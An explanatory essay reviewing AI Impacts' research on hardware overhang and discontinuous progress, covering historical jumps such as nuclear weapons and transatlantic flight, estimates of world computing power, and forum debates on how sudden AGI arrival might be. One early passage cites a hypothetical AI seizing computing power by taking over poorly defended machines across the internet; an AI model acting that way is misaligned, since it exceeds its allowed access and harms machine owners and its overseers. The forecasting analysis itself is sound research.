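# AI Impacts' research on hardware overhang and discontinuous progress

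## Hardware overhang and the first case against a sudden jump, 2015 to 2018

AI Impacts is a research group that studies questions about the future of artificial intelligence, especially those that bear on practical decisions. Early on, it began collecting cases of abrupt technological progress. Its researcher Katja Grace explained in the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Researcher Katja Grace* that the group did this because such cases could help people judge how likely AI is to improve in a sudden jump.

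One reason people give for expecting a jump is hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (July 2018), a short reference page, defines this as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software for them. Owners of that hardware could switch it to running AI, so once one powerful system existed, a large number probably would too. This might amplify the effect of human-level AI on the world. If the software instead arrived while the hardware was still expensive, the first powerful AI would cost a great deal to run, and such systems would stay rare.

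The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reported that researchers were using several definitions of overhang, and proposed one based on how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs (the computations that produce a new AI system). AI Impacts later studied overhang in the sense of rapid catch-up growth after a ban on AI development ends. Its *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) found no good example in several hundred graphs of other technologies. That search concerned pauses with an outside cause, such as a war or a regulation. AI Impacts has never directly tested the claim behind its 2018 definition, that the hardware will already exist when the software is developed.

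### Where the idea came from

The phrase "hardware overhang" is at least ten years older than the AI Impacts page. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself too slowly to matter. It then gains several orders of magnitude more computing power by renting computers or taking over poorly defended ones across the internet. He also saw a subtler overhang in processor speed. Processors of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second, but nobody knew how to use that extra speed for thinking. He wrote that getting AI right could therefore produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt".

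Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) turned this into an argument about timing. It started from several AI researchers' forecast that cheap processing power beyond that of the human brain would arrive within decades, and that the software for human-level AI would follow within about twenty years. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives their reasons for doubting that the software would follow so readily. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. To them, this suggested that progress in AI depended on rare insights, which more hardware and more researchers do little to speed up.

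Their conclusion depends on whether hardware or software is the limiting input. If hardware is, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for more copies, and growth from there can go only about as fast as hardware grows. If software is, hardware will already exceed what human-level AI needs by the time someone develops the software, and they can immediately run many copies, or faster or bigger ones. So human-level AI should arrive fairly gradually if it comes early and suddenly if it comes late. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth.

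Others described the same mechanism. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than human-level intelligence requires. In *Why we need friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) wrote of a "computing overhang" in which people copy AIs across existing machines until the AIs outnumber humanity. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) links faster hardware progress to a larger overhang and a faster intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves AI).

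*Computing overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, focuses on algorithms, saying that an overhang appears when new ones use existing machines far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example is a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is good evidence that software gains can be enormous, but weaker evidence that they come suddenly, since these took fifteen years.

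### How many minds the world's hardware could run

In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Grace (2016) attempted a rough estimate of how far hardware had run ahead of software. She needed the world's total computing power and the amount that one AI system would use. Nobody knew the second number, so she used the human brain's computing power instead, because the brain is at least one known case of hardware producing intelligent behaviour. Both numbers are in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS).

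The total came from a page that AI Impacts (2016) had published that February. The group put worldwide spending on hardware in 2015 at very roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion. The cheapest hardware it knew of cost about $3 per billion FLOPS, so a year's purchases came to between 10^20 and 5×10^20 FLOPS. It multiplied this range by three, assuming that machines last three years. It then lowered the bottom of the range, because much hardware is not the cheapest available and earlier years' purchases were probably smaller. It raised the bottom again to 2×10^20, the capacity that Hilbert and López had found for 2007 in a detailed inventory. The resulting estimate was 2×10^20 to 1.5×10^21 FLOPS at the end of 2015. The group rejected a much higher earlier estimate, of 10^22 to 10^24, because maintaining so much hardware would have cost at least 13% of world economic output.

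Estimates of the brain's computing power were far looser. They ran from 3×10^13 to 10^25 FLOPS, with a median of 10^18. Dividing the hardware by the median brain gives:

- 2×10^20 ÷ 10^18 = 200 minds
- 1.5×10^21 ÷ 10^18 = 1,500 minds

Grace compared this with the extra minds available to a project that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages, and gave Facebook as an example. It would be remarkable to have, but it would not be larger in scale than everything else in the world. The most generous combination, the high hardware figure with the lowest brain estimate, gives 1.5×10^21 ÷ 3×10^13, or about 50 million minds, which was under 1% of the world's population. With the highest brain estimate, all the computers on Earth together could not have run one mind.

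Hardware growth would not raise the number of minds quickly either. At 25% a year, the rate Grace used for most of her projections, hardware multiplies about 70,000 times in fifty years and the number of minds rises from 1,500 to roughly 100 million, though she told readers not to trust a projection that long.

On the median figures, someone who had found the right software in 2016 would have had enough hardware to match the brains of a large research department, but far too little to match those of all humanity. That is a much smaller overhang than Muehlhauser and Bostrom had in mind. But this result depends almost entirely on the brain estimate, whose top is more than three hundred billion times its bottom, while the two ends of the hardware range differ by a factor of less than eight. The count would also change if the software needed more or less computing than a brain. AI Impacts has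 since marked the hardware page as out of date and warned that its contents may have been inaccurate even for 2015, so the result cannot replace a count based on today's far larger stock of AI chips.

### The 2018 case against a jump

Grace next turned from the quantity of hardware to the reasons for expecting a jump at all. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), she wrote that debate over whether a small group or an AI system could take over the world had changed few minds, and that much of the evidence was in private conversations. She therefore collected the arguments in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published on 23 February 2018. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A discontinuity is an advance that lifts some measure of progress well above its earlier trend, and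 AI Impacts measured its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivered at once. The group cared about such jumps because they would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

AI Impacts took its starting estimate from the base rate of sudden jumps, meaning how often they happen across all technologies, which it judged to be extremely low. It then reviewed eleven arguments that AGI is an exception and found none convincing, though it called the question open and noted that many thinkers disagreed. Three of the eleven are similar to the hardware overhang argument.

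The deployment scaling argument is that developing an advanced AI system takes great effort but copying it takes very little, so soon after the first AGI there could be a huge number of them, and the total amount of intelligence in the world would jump. AI Impacts answered that nearly every product is like this, and software most of all, so if easy copying caused jumps "we would see them everywhere". It thought we don't because something slightly worse usually came before, also in many copies. For example, a new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each machine it replaces a player that was nearly as good, and people who already have a decent player are in no hurry to switch.

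**Train versus test.** Developers use computation to search for a workable AGI design, to train a system, and to run the trained system. The search probably takes far more computation than the training, and the training far more than the running. So by the time anyone has enough hardware for a successful search, hardware must be plentiful enough to train many systems quickly and run vast numbers of them. Of the three arguments, this one comes closest to an overhang, because it gives a reason to expect spare hardware when AGI is first developed. AI Impacts treated it as a special case of deployment scaling and gave the same answer, that the many new systems would replace many somewhat worse ones. It was less sure of this answer and allowed that it might have missed a stronger form of the argument.

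The brain scaling argument holds that AI systems might improve disproportionately when developers give them more hardware, because modest differences in brain size seem to matter so much. Humans are vastly more successful than their closest relatives and differ from them in brain size, among other things. Brain size also appears to correlate with intelligence among humans. AI Impacts doubted the evolutionary evidence, since natural selection did not specifically favor the things humans happen to be good at. It also argued that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using enormous amounts of it well before AGI, since it would be odd to leave such an easy improvement until last. A commenter in the online reading group on Bostrom's book had made much the same objection under *Superintelligence 6*.

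### When the reply works

If the reply about slightly worse software is right, spare hardware can make a jump larger when something else causes it, but it is hard to see how spare hardware could cause one.

The comparison with audio players holds only if a nearly equal program exists and is already running on the machines in question. The definition of overhang makes the second condition doubtful, because it concerns hardware that people would divert from other uses. An office computer that runs spreadsheets has no slightly worse AGI to replace. If AI systems stayed just below the quality at which companies find them worth running, a small improvement could greatly increase the number in use without a sudden advance in the software. AI Impacts had a partial answer to such threshold effects. It argued that when people can see a large reward just ahead, they spend money and effort to reach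 it until the cost has offset much of the gain. It described this answer as theoretical and did not know how well the evidence supported it.

The first condition matters more. If the first capable software has no near-equal predecessor, the reply fails. AI Impacts acknowledged this, writing that human-level software that appeared in 2018 would have been far better than anything computers were then doing and might have spread quickly across a lot of hardware. It argued that the software itself would already have been the discontinuity. Bostrom had described in *Superintelligence* how this could happen. If programmers lack one key insight for a long time while solving everything else, the final breakthrough could take AI from below human level to far above it with no stage in between. This is also the situation in which Shulman and Sandberg expected the largest overhang.

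In *Takeoff speeds*, published the day after the AI Impacts page, Christiano (2018) thought the opposite more likely. He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. This is a sound expectation where many people are working on the same problem and can recognise partial success. A commenter under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* questioned whether people can recognise it, since they may take a long time to notice a big breakthrough, "during which an overhang builds up". AI Impacts could still say that an explanation of this sort has to come from the nature of the missing idea or from human slowness, and that idle computers add nothing to it. The disagreement is therefore about software, and the amount of spare hardware affects only how much a surprise in software would matter.

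The page's remaining arguments concern the gap between humans and other hominids, an intelligence explosion, a single simple algorithm behind intelligence, technologies that start at a high level, the game-playing program AlphaZero, uneven skills, payoff thresholds, and the moment when AI becomes competitive with people.

In discussing the argument about a single algorithm, AI Impacts considered the possibility that deep learning is already that algorithm and researchers lack only enough hardware to run it. It noted that some people expect a jump in that case too, and promised to discuss "discontinuity in hardware" in a later section. As of August 2026, the page still lacked that section and described it as forthcoming. The 2018 case therefore covers hardware that is already available when new software arrives, but not sudden growth in the hardware itself.

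The case also depends heavily on its premise that large jumps are rare. If they are rare, cheap copying cannot cause many of them, and neither can simplicity, since simple inventions are common. AI Impacts answered the argument from uneven skills in the same way. By February 2018 the group had verified around five jumps worth more than about ten years of earlier progress: nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and some faster aeroplanes. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* reports that as late as 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. The group knew of several other probable jumps and was still looking. It had not closely examined recent AI progress, and wrote that even one substantial jump there, on a measure people had been trying to improve, would make it expect more jumps around AGI. Its research on the history of technology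 was meant to check whether large jumps really are rare.

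## The search for jumps in 38 historical trends, 2015 to 2020

AI Impacts started looking for sudden jumps in technological progress three years before it published its case against one in AI. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) begins with explosives. An amount of explosive that could have blown up one tree stump in the year 800 could have blown up a little more than three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later. Grace called such jumps "historical exceptions", and AI Impacts wanted to know how rare they were.

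In August 2015, when AI Impacts knew of only two good examples of discontinuous progress, it began offering roughly $50 to $500 for each additional one. *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015) described the scheme as an experiment. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, entrants had to send a short description with sources, ideally including measurements of some quantity over time. The offer closed in November 2016. The group also asked on Facebook and Quora and searched for images of steep graphs, and eventually had about ninety suggestions. In December 2019 it had still not started or not finished examining around fifty of them.

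### How the group measured a jump

For each suggestion it investigated, the group first chose what to measure. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that one invention can affect many quantities. A new cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, might increase the amount one worker can clean in a day, lower the cost of clean cotton, or reduce injuries. Researchers left out measures where a jump would mean nothing, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and preferred those that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data.

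They then estimated how fast progress had been before each new record. They nearly always treated the earlier trend as linear, growing by the same amount each year, or exponential, growing by the same percentage each year, and leaned towards exponential when in doubt. They started a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row, because a single jump did not persuade them that progress had permanently sped up.

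With that rate they could calculate the size of a discontinuity:

size in years = (progress since the last record ÷ yearly progress on the earlier trend) − years since the last record

In the group's example, a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and reached its last record, 600 units, five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and they took five years to arrive, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. The group called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of at least 100 years large. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses doublings instead of units.

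Because the formula subtracts the years that passed, catching up after a delay does not count as a jump. Suppose the same quantity stays at 600 for a century and then rises to 800 in one step. That is again 100 years of progress, but it took 100 years, so the size of the jump is zero. If a ban held a technology back and it then returned to its old trend in one step, the group would not have recorded a jump.

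A high number can also come from a poor historical record. Columbus's second voyage counts as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic because it was much faster than his first. AI Impacts attributed this to chance, his crew's experience, and the fact that on the second voyage they were heading for the place they reached. A researcher therefore used personal judgment to decide whether each jump was a clear departure from a well-established trend. The group called the jumps that met this test robust, and Columbus's was not one of them.

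### Results from the 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated April 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It reports that 20 of them contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and that 12 (32%) contained a large robust one. The researchers counted 88 jumps altogether, of which 20 were robust. One event can cause jumps in several trends, and ten events caused all the large robust ones.

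| Event | Year | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
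| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | Highest altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
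| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material carries electricity without resistance | 140 |

On average, a trend had a large robust jump in about 0.1% of its years, but these jumps accounted for 14% of its progress. The 0.1% figure is the better starting point for estimating the chance of a jump in AI in a particular year. The 14% figure is better for estimating the chance that AI passes a particular level, such as human ability, during a jump, because one large jump passes many levels at once.

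Both figures are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts picked these trends because somebody suspected they contained a jump, so it described its results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. But the researchers studied some trends only for limited periods, so they may have missed jumps outside them. Grace wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that much of the data seemed somewhat unreliable, but that she would be surprised if closer checking added or removed more than three of the robust events.

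Jumps were much more common in the 16 trends that concerned product features, which are desirable qualities of a usable object that are not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Those trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. In 2015, AI Impacts had guessed that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are plenty of small ones to find. The Atlantic crossing records weakly support this guess. Progress was gradual while shipping companies competed for the fastest crossing, and more uneven once aircraft held the record and fewer people seemed to be pursuing it.

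The figure of 4.6 depends heavily on two subjects, however. Four trends for the heights of buildings and other structures and two for the size of Royal Navy ships account for at least 37 of the 73 jumps in product features. Many of the 37 are repeats of the same event. The Eiffel Tower, for example, appears in three of the height trends.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to occur when the pace of progress changes. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. If the connection is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming. Grace called this a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

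Part of the connection may come from the method. The group kept comparing new records with the old, slower trend until it found two jumps in a row, so the first records of any faster period would tend to look like jumps. Progress also stopped for a very long time after some jumps. For example, nobody built a structure taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

### Nuclear weapons

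Nuclear weapons, the case that started the project, are still among the largest jumps. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of an explosive. Between the year 800 and 1942, the best explosive went from about 0.5 to just under 2, which is almost two doublings, or one every 600 years or so. Fat Man, a 1945 bomb, reached about 4,500. That is a little over eleven more doublings, which would have taken roughly 7,000 years at the old pace. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still gave more than 3,000 years.

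Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, looked for the cause of the jump in physics. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per weight as chemical ones, and no known material falls between the two. A bomb also needs a critical mass, the minimum amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, so she thought engineers could not have started with weak nuclear bombs and improved them. A reader objected that weak ones are possible, citing an American weapon with the power of only ten tons of TNT. Someone replied that even this weapon seemed comparable to other nuclear weapons for its weight. AI Impacts' case study attributes the jump to the energy gap and not directly to the chain reaction.

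There was also little time for anyone to build a slightly worse version first. Physicists mostly began to think nuclear weapons were plausible around 1939, and the United States had built them within six years. Bostrom had this kind of late insight in mind for AI, and nuclear weapons show that it can happen in a major technology.

On cost, the picture is completely different. AI Impacts estimated, in 2014 dollars, what it cost to produce the explosive power of one ton of TNT:

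- ammonium nitrate, a common ingredient of bombs: $5,600
- TNT: about $10,500
- one more early nuclear bomb, once the factories existed: $16,800
- an average early nuclear bomb, including the cost of developing it: $111,000

The conventional prices cover only the explosive material, not the rest of the bomb, so the true difference was smaller. The group had too few earlier prices to calculate a discontinuity, but it found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were any cheaper. AI could also jump in ability without becoming cheap, in which case the first powerful systems would be rare.

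### Speed that did not count until range caught up

Ships were long the fastest way across the Atlantic, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a modified bomber. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the liners' record, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

Aircraft had reached that speed gradually. Grace pointed out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and a crossing was about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became faster for sixteen years without affecting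 the Atlantic record, and when they could fly far enough to cross, the record jumped to reflect all of those gains at once.

Missiles produced a similar but larger jump. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots, while the previous record in AI Impacts' data was 288 knots. *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the jump at around 500 years of progress. The group was unsure of the missile's exact speed but confident that the jump was at least 100 years. For a smaller jump, the missile would have had to average under 2,314 knots over the ground, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

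A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can only go far by going fast. Grace calculated that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. Rockets could therefore enter the record of Atlantic crossing speeds only at a speed far above anything already in it, however gradually they had improved until then. She thought that anyone following the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

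These two cases are the closest historical parallel to a hardware overhang. In both, speed increased for years without affecting the trend because range was too short, and the accumulated gains appeared all at once when range became long enough. Computing hardware could build up in the same way while the software for powerful AI is missing. This comparison is an inference, since AI Impacts did not collect the cases to test the overhang claim, and Grace only asked whether thresholds of this kind are common.

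The parallel is flawed in an important way, because partly capable AI software already runs on today's hardware and improves when the hardware does. Much of the gain from new chips therefore appears as they arrive, which leaves less for a sudden jump later. Before 1919, by contrast, better aeroplanes did not improve the record, because an aeroplane that could fly only halfway across the Atlantic could not cross it. The parallel would be closer for an ability that AI systems lack entirely until some piece of software exists.

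Another difference is that an overhang would multiply the number of AI systems, whereas Alcock and Brown's flight raised the top speed of an Atlantic crossing but did not lead at once to many aircraft making it.

### How the choice of trend changes the answer

The SS Great Eastern, a British passenger ship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships because AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships. This is a fair substitute, because the largest ship of any kind three years before the Great Eastern was only slightly bigger than those warships. The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight.

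The warships' sizes fit a hyperbola better than an exponential. A hyperbola of this kind gets steeper until it reaches infinity on a definite date. AI Impacts found that 1 ÷ tonnage³ had been falling in nearly a straight line, which would reach zero in about 1869. On that curve, people should have expected ships of any size by 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most about 11 years early. The jump of some 400 years shrinks to 11 or 13 years, depending on the measure of size, and the Royal Navy's jumps of more than ten years disappear.

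Ship sizes then followed neither curve. They did not become infinite, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the Great Eastern on many measures. The Great Eastern lost money for years and never filled its cargo holds. AI Impacts kept it on the list of large robust discontinuities because it normally assumes linear or exponential growth. The lower figure is poor evidence that progress was smooth, since under the hyperbola even a larger ship could not have produced a higher one. For any accelerating trend, the size of a jump will depend on a similar choice of curve.

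One of the group's two AI trends had a different problem, caused by its very short record. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns from examples), entered ImageNet, an annual competition in labelling pictures. It got 16.4% of them wrong, while every other team in the competition's first three years got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives three sizes for this jump: 3 years using the error rate, 4 using its logarithm, and 6 using 1 ÷ the error rate. The group thought the last two more sensible, because going from 50% to 49% wrong is easier than going from 2% to 1%.

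All three are below the ten-year threshold, so AlexNet does not count as a discontinuity. But there were only two earlier competitions to compare it with, and it could hardly have reached the threshold on the plain error rate. In one year, it cut the error rate by about nine percentage points, which was worth some four years of earlier progress. A ten-year discontinuity would have needed eleven years' worth, or about 25 points, which was nearly all the remaining error. AlexNet is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is smooth. The group's other AI trend, the strength of chess programs, had no ten-year jump either.

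### More common than expected

Grace wrote in 2020 that discontinuities, especially large ones, were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common. Two years earlier, AI Impacts had thought they were extremely rare. She said she had given too much weight to how hard it was to find good examples, since many of the early suggestions had turned out not to be jumps. The group later received better suggestions and came across many jumps where it had not particularly been looking. With its more systematic method, the group also found many that do not look remarkable on a graph, and she was unsure how much those matter.

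This weakens the premise of the 2018 case. It weakens the reply about cheap copying less, because that reply requires only that jumps don't happen everywhere. Even though the group chose the 38 trends because they might contain a jump, 26 had no large, robust one.

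## Objections, a second sample and a test in chess, 2020 to 2022

After Grace published her summary of the 38 trends in April 2020, readers on LessWrong questioned how AI Impacts had measured jumps and chosen its cases. Forum members also produced their own evidence, including a second sample of technologies and experiments with chess programs.

### Counting in calendar years

One reader objected that AI Impacts measured every jump in years, although some fields move much faster than others. Technology now improves so quickly that a recent invention would need an enormous advance to be 100 years ahead of its trend.

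One of the group's own cases shows how much the speed of the trend matters. In *Description vs simulated prediction*, the AI Impacts researcher Korzekwa (2020) reports that the longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 to 564 metres between 1826 and 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record, adding more than 500 metres, which was over a century of progress at that rate. For a quantity that already doubles every two years, nearly doubling the record equals a little under two years of progress. A ten-year jump there would require a 32-fold increase, and a 100-year jump would require fifty doublings, or about a quadrillion-fold increase. Explosives before 1945, by contrast, took some 600 years to double in power for their weight, so a new one only 12% better than the last could have been 100 years ahead.

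Grace's results loosely fit the objection. Most of the jumps came after 1800, but seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960. If such events were equally likely in every year from 1900 to 2020, at least seven of nine would fall in the first half about 9% of the time, so the pattern could easily be chance.

The reader suggested plotting each trend against some measure of general technological progress instead of time, and suspected that AlexNet would then count as a discontinuity. Choosing such a measure is hard, and a different axis can also make jumps smaller. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* notes that the jump in ability from the Go program AlphaGo to its successor AlphaZero looks much less pronounced when plotted against the effort spent on learning. One advantage of using calendar years is that governments and companies need calendar time to react.

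### Sempere's 50 technologies

AI Impacts had deliberately looked for jumps, so its figure of 32% could not serve as a base rate for technology in general. Nuño Sempere, who had experience in forecasting, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list's editors were probably not thinking about jumps, although he noted that they may have favoured examples that were familiar or from English-speaking countries.

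For most of the technologies, he read the Wikipedia article and then used his own judgment. He did not require numerical data, because he wanted his estimate to cover all discontinuities, not only the measurable ones. He thought that 19 of the 50 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Of the 32 definite or possible cases, he called 12 big, 9 medium and 11 small. The big ones were printing, petroleum, aluminium production, aviation, radio, radar, rockets, spaceflight, nuclear weapons, cars, transistors and PCR, a method of copying DNA.

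Sempere found a big discontinuity in 24% of the sample, but he did not use "big" to mean 100 years of progress. To get closer to AI Impacts' standard, he assumed that a thorough investigation would confirm a third of the big ones as large and robust. That leaves 4 of the 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. He suspected that the robustness test excludes real jumps that lack good data, and was surprised that AI Impacts had not counted the fall in book prices after the printing press arrived in Europe.

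He also estimated how often big discontinuities occur. When he counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year, which matches AI Impacts' rate. But some of these technologies have histories of thousands of years in which very little happened. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the average wait fell to 88 years, or roughly 1% a year. The 1% applies only to technologies that have a big discontinuity at all. Combined with the 10%, it gives about 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random.

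For AI, he raised the chance of a large robust discontinuity to 30% and the yearly rate, if there is one, to 2%. He said he had not made these adjustments in a principled way and that more thought might change the numbers substantially. The 30% is therefore a personal guess, and the sample supports only the 10%.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group's percentage and Sempere's describe different stages of selection:

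1. all technologies
2. those that somebody suggests as a possible discontinuity
3. those that still look promising after a little research
4. those in which the data contain a jump of more than ten years
5. those in which a jump is large and robust

AI Impacts' 32% is the share of technologies at stage 3 that reached stage 5. Sempere had roughly estimated that a quarter of technologies at stage 1 reach stage 3. This supports his multiplying the two shares, since about a third of that quarter would go on to reach stage 5.

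The researcher could also check the second step, because AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies. It had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Excluding one case that Sempere had marked as uncertain gives three out of seven, a little over 40%. Applying that rate to his 12 big cases gives about five technologies, or 10% of the 50. Sempere pointed out that eight cases are too few to tell the estimates apart. If the true rate were 32%, finding two discontinuities in eight cases and finding three would be almost equally likely, at 28% and 27%.

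The researcher was more worried about the size of the categories. A broad category like robotics contains many more technologies than a narrow one like condoms, so it may well contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere divided his sample into broad and narrow subjects and found big discontinuities in 24% of each group, although medium ones were more common in the broad subjects (29% against 10%). This is some evidence against the worry, but he decided which subjects were broad partly by intuition.

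When Sempere later compared his 24% with a guess of about 5% for AI, a commenter replied that the two figures were for different events. Sempere's was the chance of a big jump at any time in a field's history, while the 5% covered only a jump around the point where AI first reaches roughly human-level intelligence. The commenter added that people had already worked on AI for sixty years and had probably found many of the easy improvements.

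The same commenter doubted several of the 12. For example, the use of petroleum may have risen sharply without any sudden improvement in people's ability to heat their homes or travel. Sempere had linked the transistor's jump to the MOSFET, the type that later made computer chips possible, but early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they eventually replaced. Another participant cited data showing that the growth of computing power per dollar hardly changed when the MOSFET appeared in 1959. These objections suggest that 24% is too high a figure for sudden gains in what people can do.

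One of Sempere's cases would have been a historical example of hardware overhang if his explanation was right. He had suggested that the Chinese already had printing technology but used it for a difficult script, and that it suddenly became much more productive when Europeans applied it to the Latin alphabet. A commenter replied that Chinese and European printers almost certainly had no contact, and that Gutenberg's most important innovation, a way of casting large amounts of metal type from a mould, had no Chinese precedent. Sempere then marked his explanation as probably wrong.

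### Hindsight and time to react

Another commenter on Sempere's results thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless for thinking about AI risk. The commenter argued that with enough archives, variables and hindsight, somebody can find a measure on which nearly any development looks smooth. Coronavirus case numbers, for example, followed a smooth curve. If a few specialists watch a number rise for several years without knowing where it will lead, that doesn't help anyone else. The commenter wondered how continuous the progress of large ships had seemed to the Aztecs, and proposed asking whether other large groups could notice a change and make decisions in time.

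Sempere answered that he had not explained jumps away like this. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last, and he had still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast. Radar had also affected German decisions, since German submarines became much less effective. He added that if he had been too ready to see continuity, his 12 big cases would be a minimum.

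That defends his count well, but it does not show how much warning people usually get, which neither he nor AI Impacts measured. AI Impacts was partly protected against hindsight because it compared each record only with earlier ones, so later records could not smooth out a jump. But its researchers still chose the measures after the fact, and the Great Eastern had shown how much a result can depend on the choice of curve.

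*Continuity Assumptions* argues that when AI improves gradually, overseers can notice important variables rising more steeply and slow down or stop, whereas with a true jump it is usually too late. But commenters discussing AlphaGo pointed out that its progress may well have been gradual inside DeepMind, the company that built it, while the public saw a sudden victory over a top player. Outsiders would have needed DeepMind's internal test results to get any warning from that trend.

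### Whether a rise in spending could cause a jump

Sempere raised his estimate partly because GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was "maybe a discontinuity". It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The largest earlier model, Microsoft's Turing NLG, had 17 billion and was only about four months older.

A commenter disagreed, saying that OpenAI had noticed a regular relationship between the resources put into a language model and its performance, spent more, and found that the relationship still held. The commenter said any jump was in spending, not technology. Another commenter replied that several of AI Impacts' historical discontinuities had also come from sudden increases in spending. This second commenter added that a model might follow the trend in predicting text and still jump in something that matters more, such as reasoning or writing code, but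 agreed that GPT-3 probably had not.

The first commenter then estimated how big a jump in spending could be by supposing that the United States had secretly run an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project for the previous five years. It would have cost about $1 trillion, while the largest AI projects of the time cost about $100 million. The difference is a factor of 10,000, or just over 13 doublings. At the growth rate the commenter assumed, ordinary projects would have made the same increase in slightly under four years, so the jump would not count even as a moderate discontinuity.

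The result depends on that growth rate, a doubling about every three and a half months. With one doubling a year, the same increase would equal 13 years of growth and would count as moderate. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that the fast trend could have continued until a single project cost $1 trillion. It supports the objection about calendar years better than it supports the claim that a secret project would surprise nobody.

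### Chess software on old computers

In August 2020 a LessWrong user called hippke tried to measure a hardware overhang in chess. The post, *Measuring hardware overhang*, is about how much computing power better software saves, not how many powerful systems the world's hardware could run.

The experiment used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. Hippke ran 10,000 matches of Stockfish 8 against slower versions of itself and several older programs, varying how many positions it could examine in a game. Hippke used the results to give it an Elo rating at each speed. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the results of games between them. Hippke then matched the speeds to the processors of different years.

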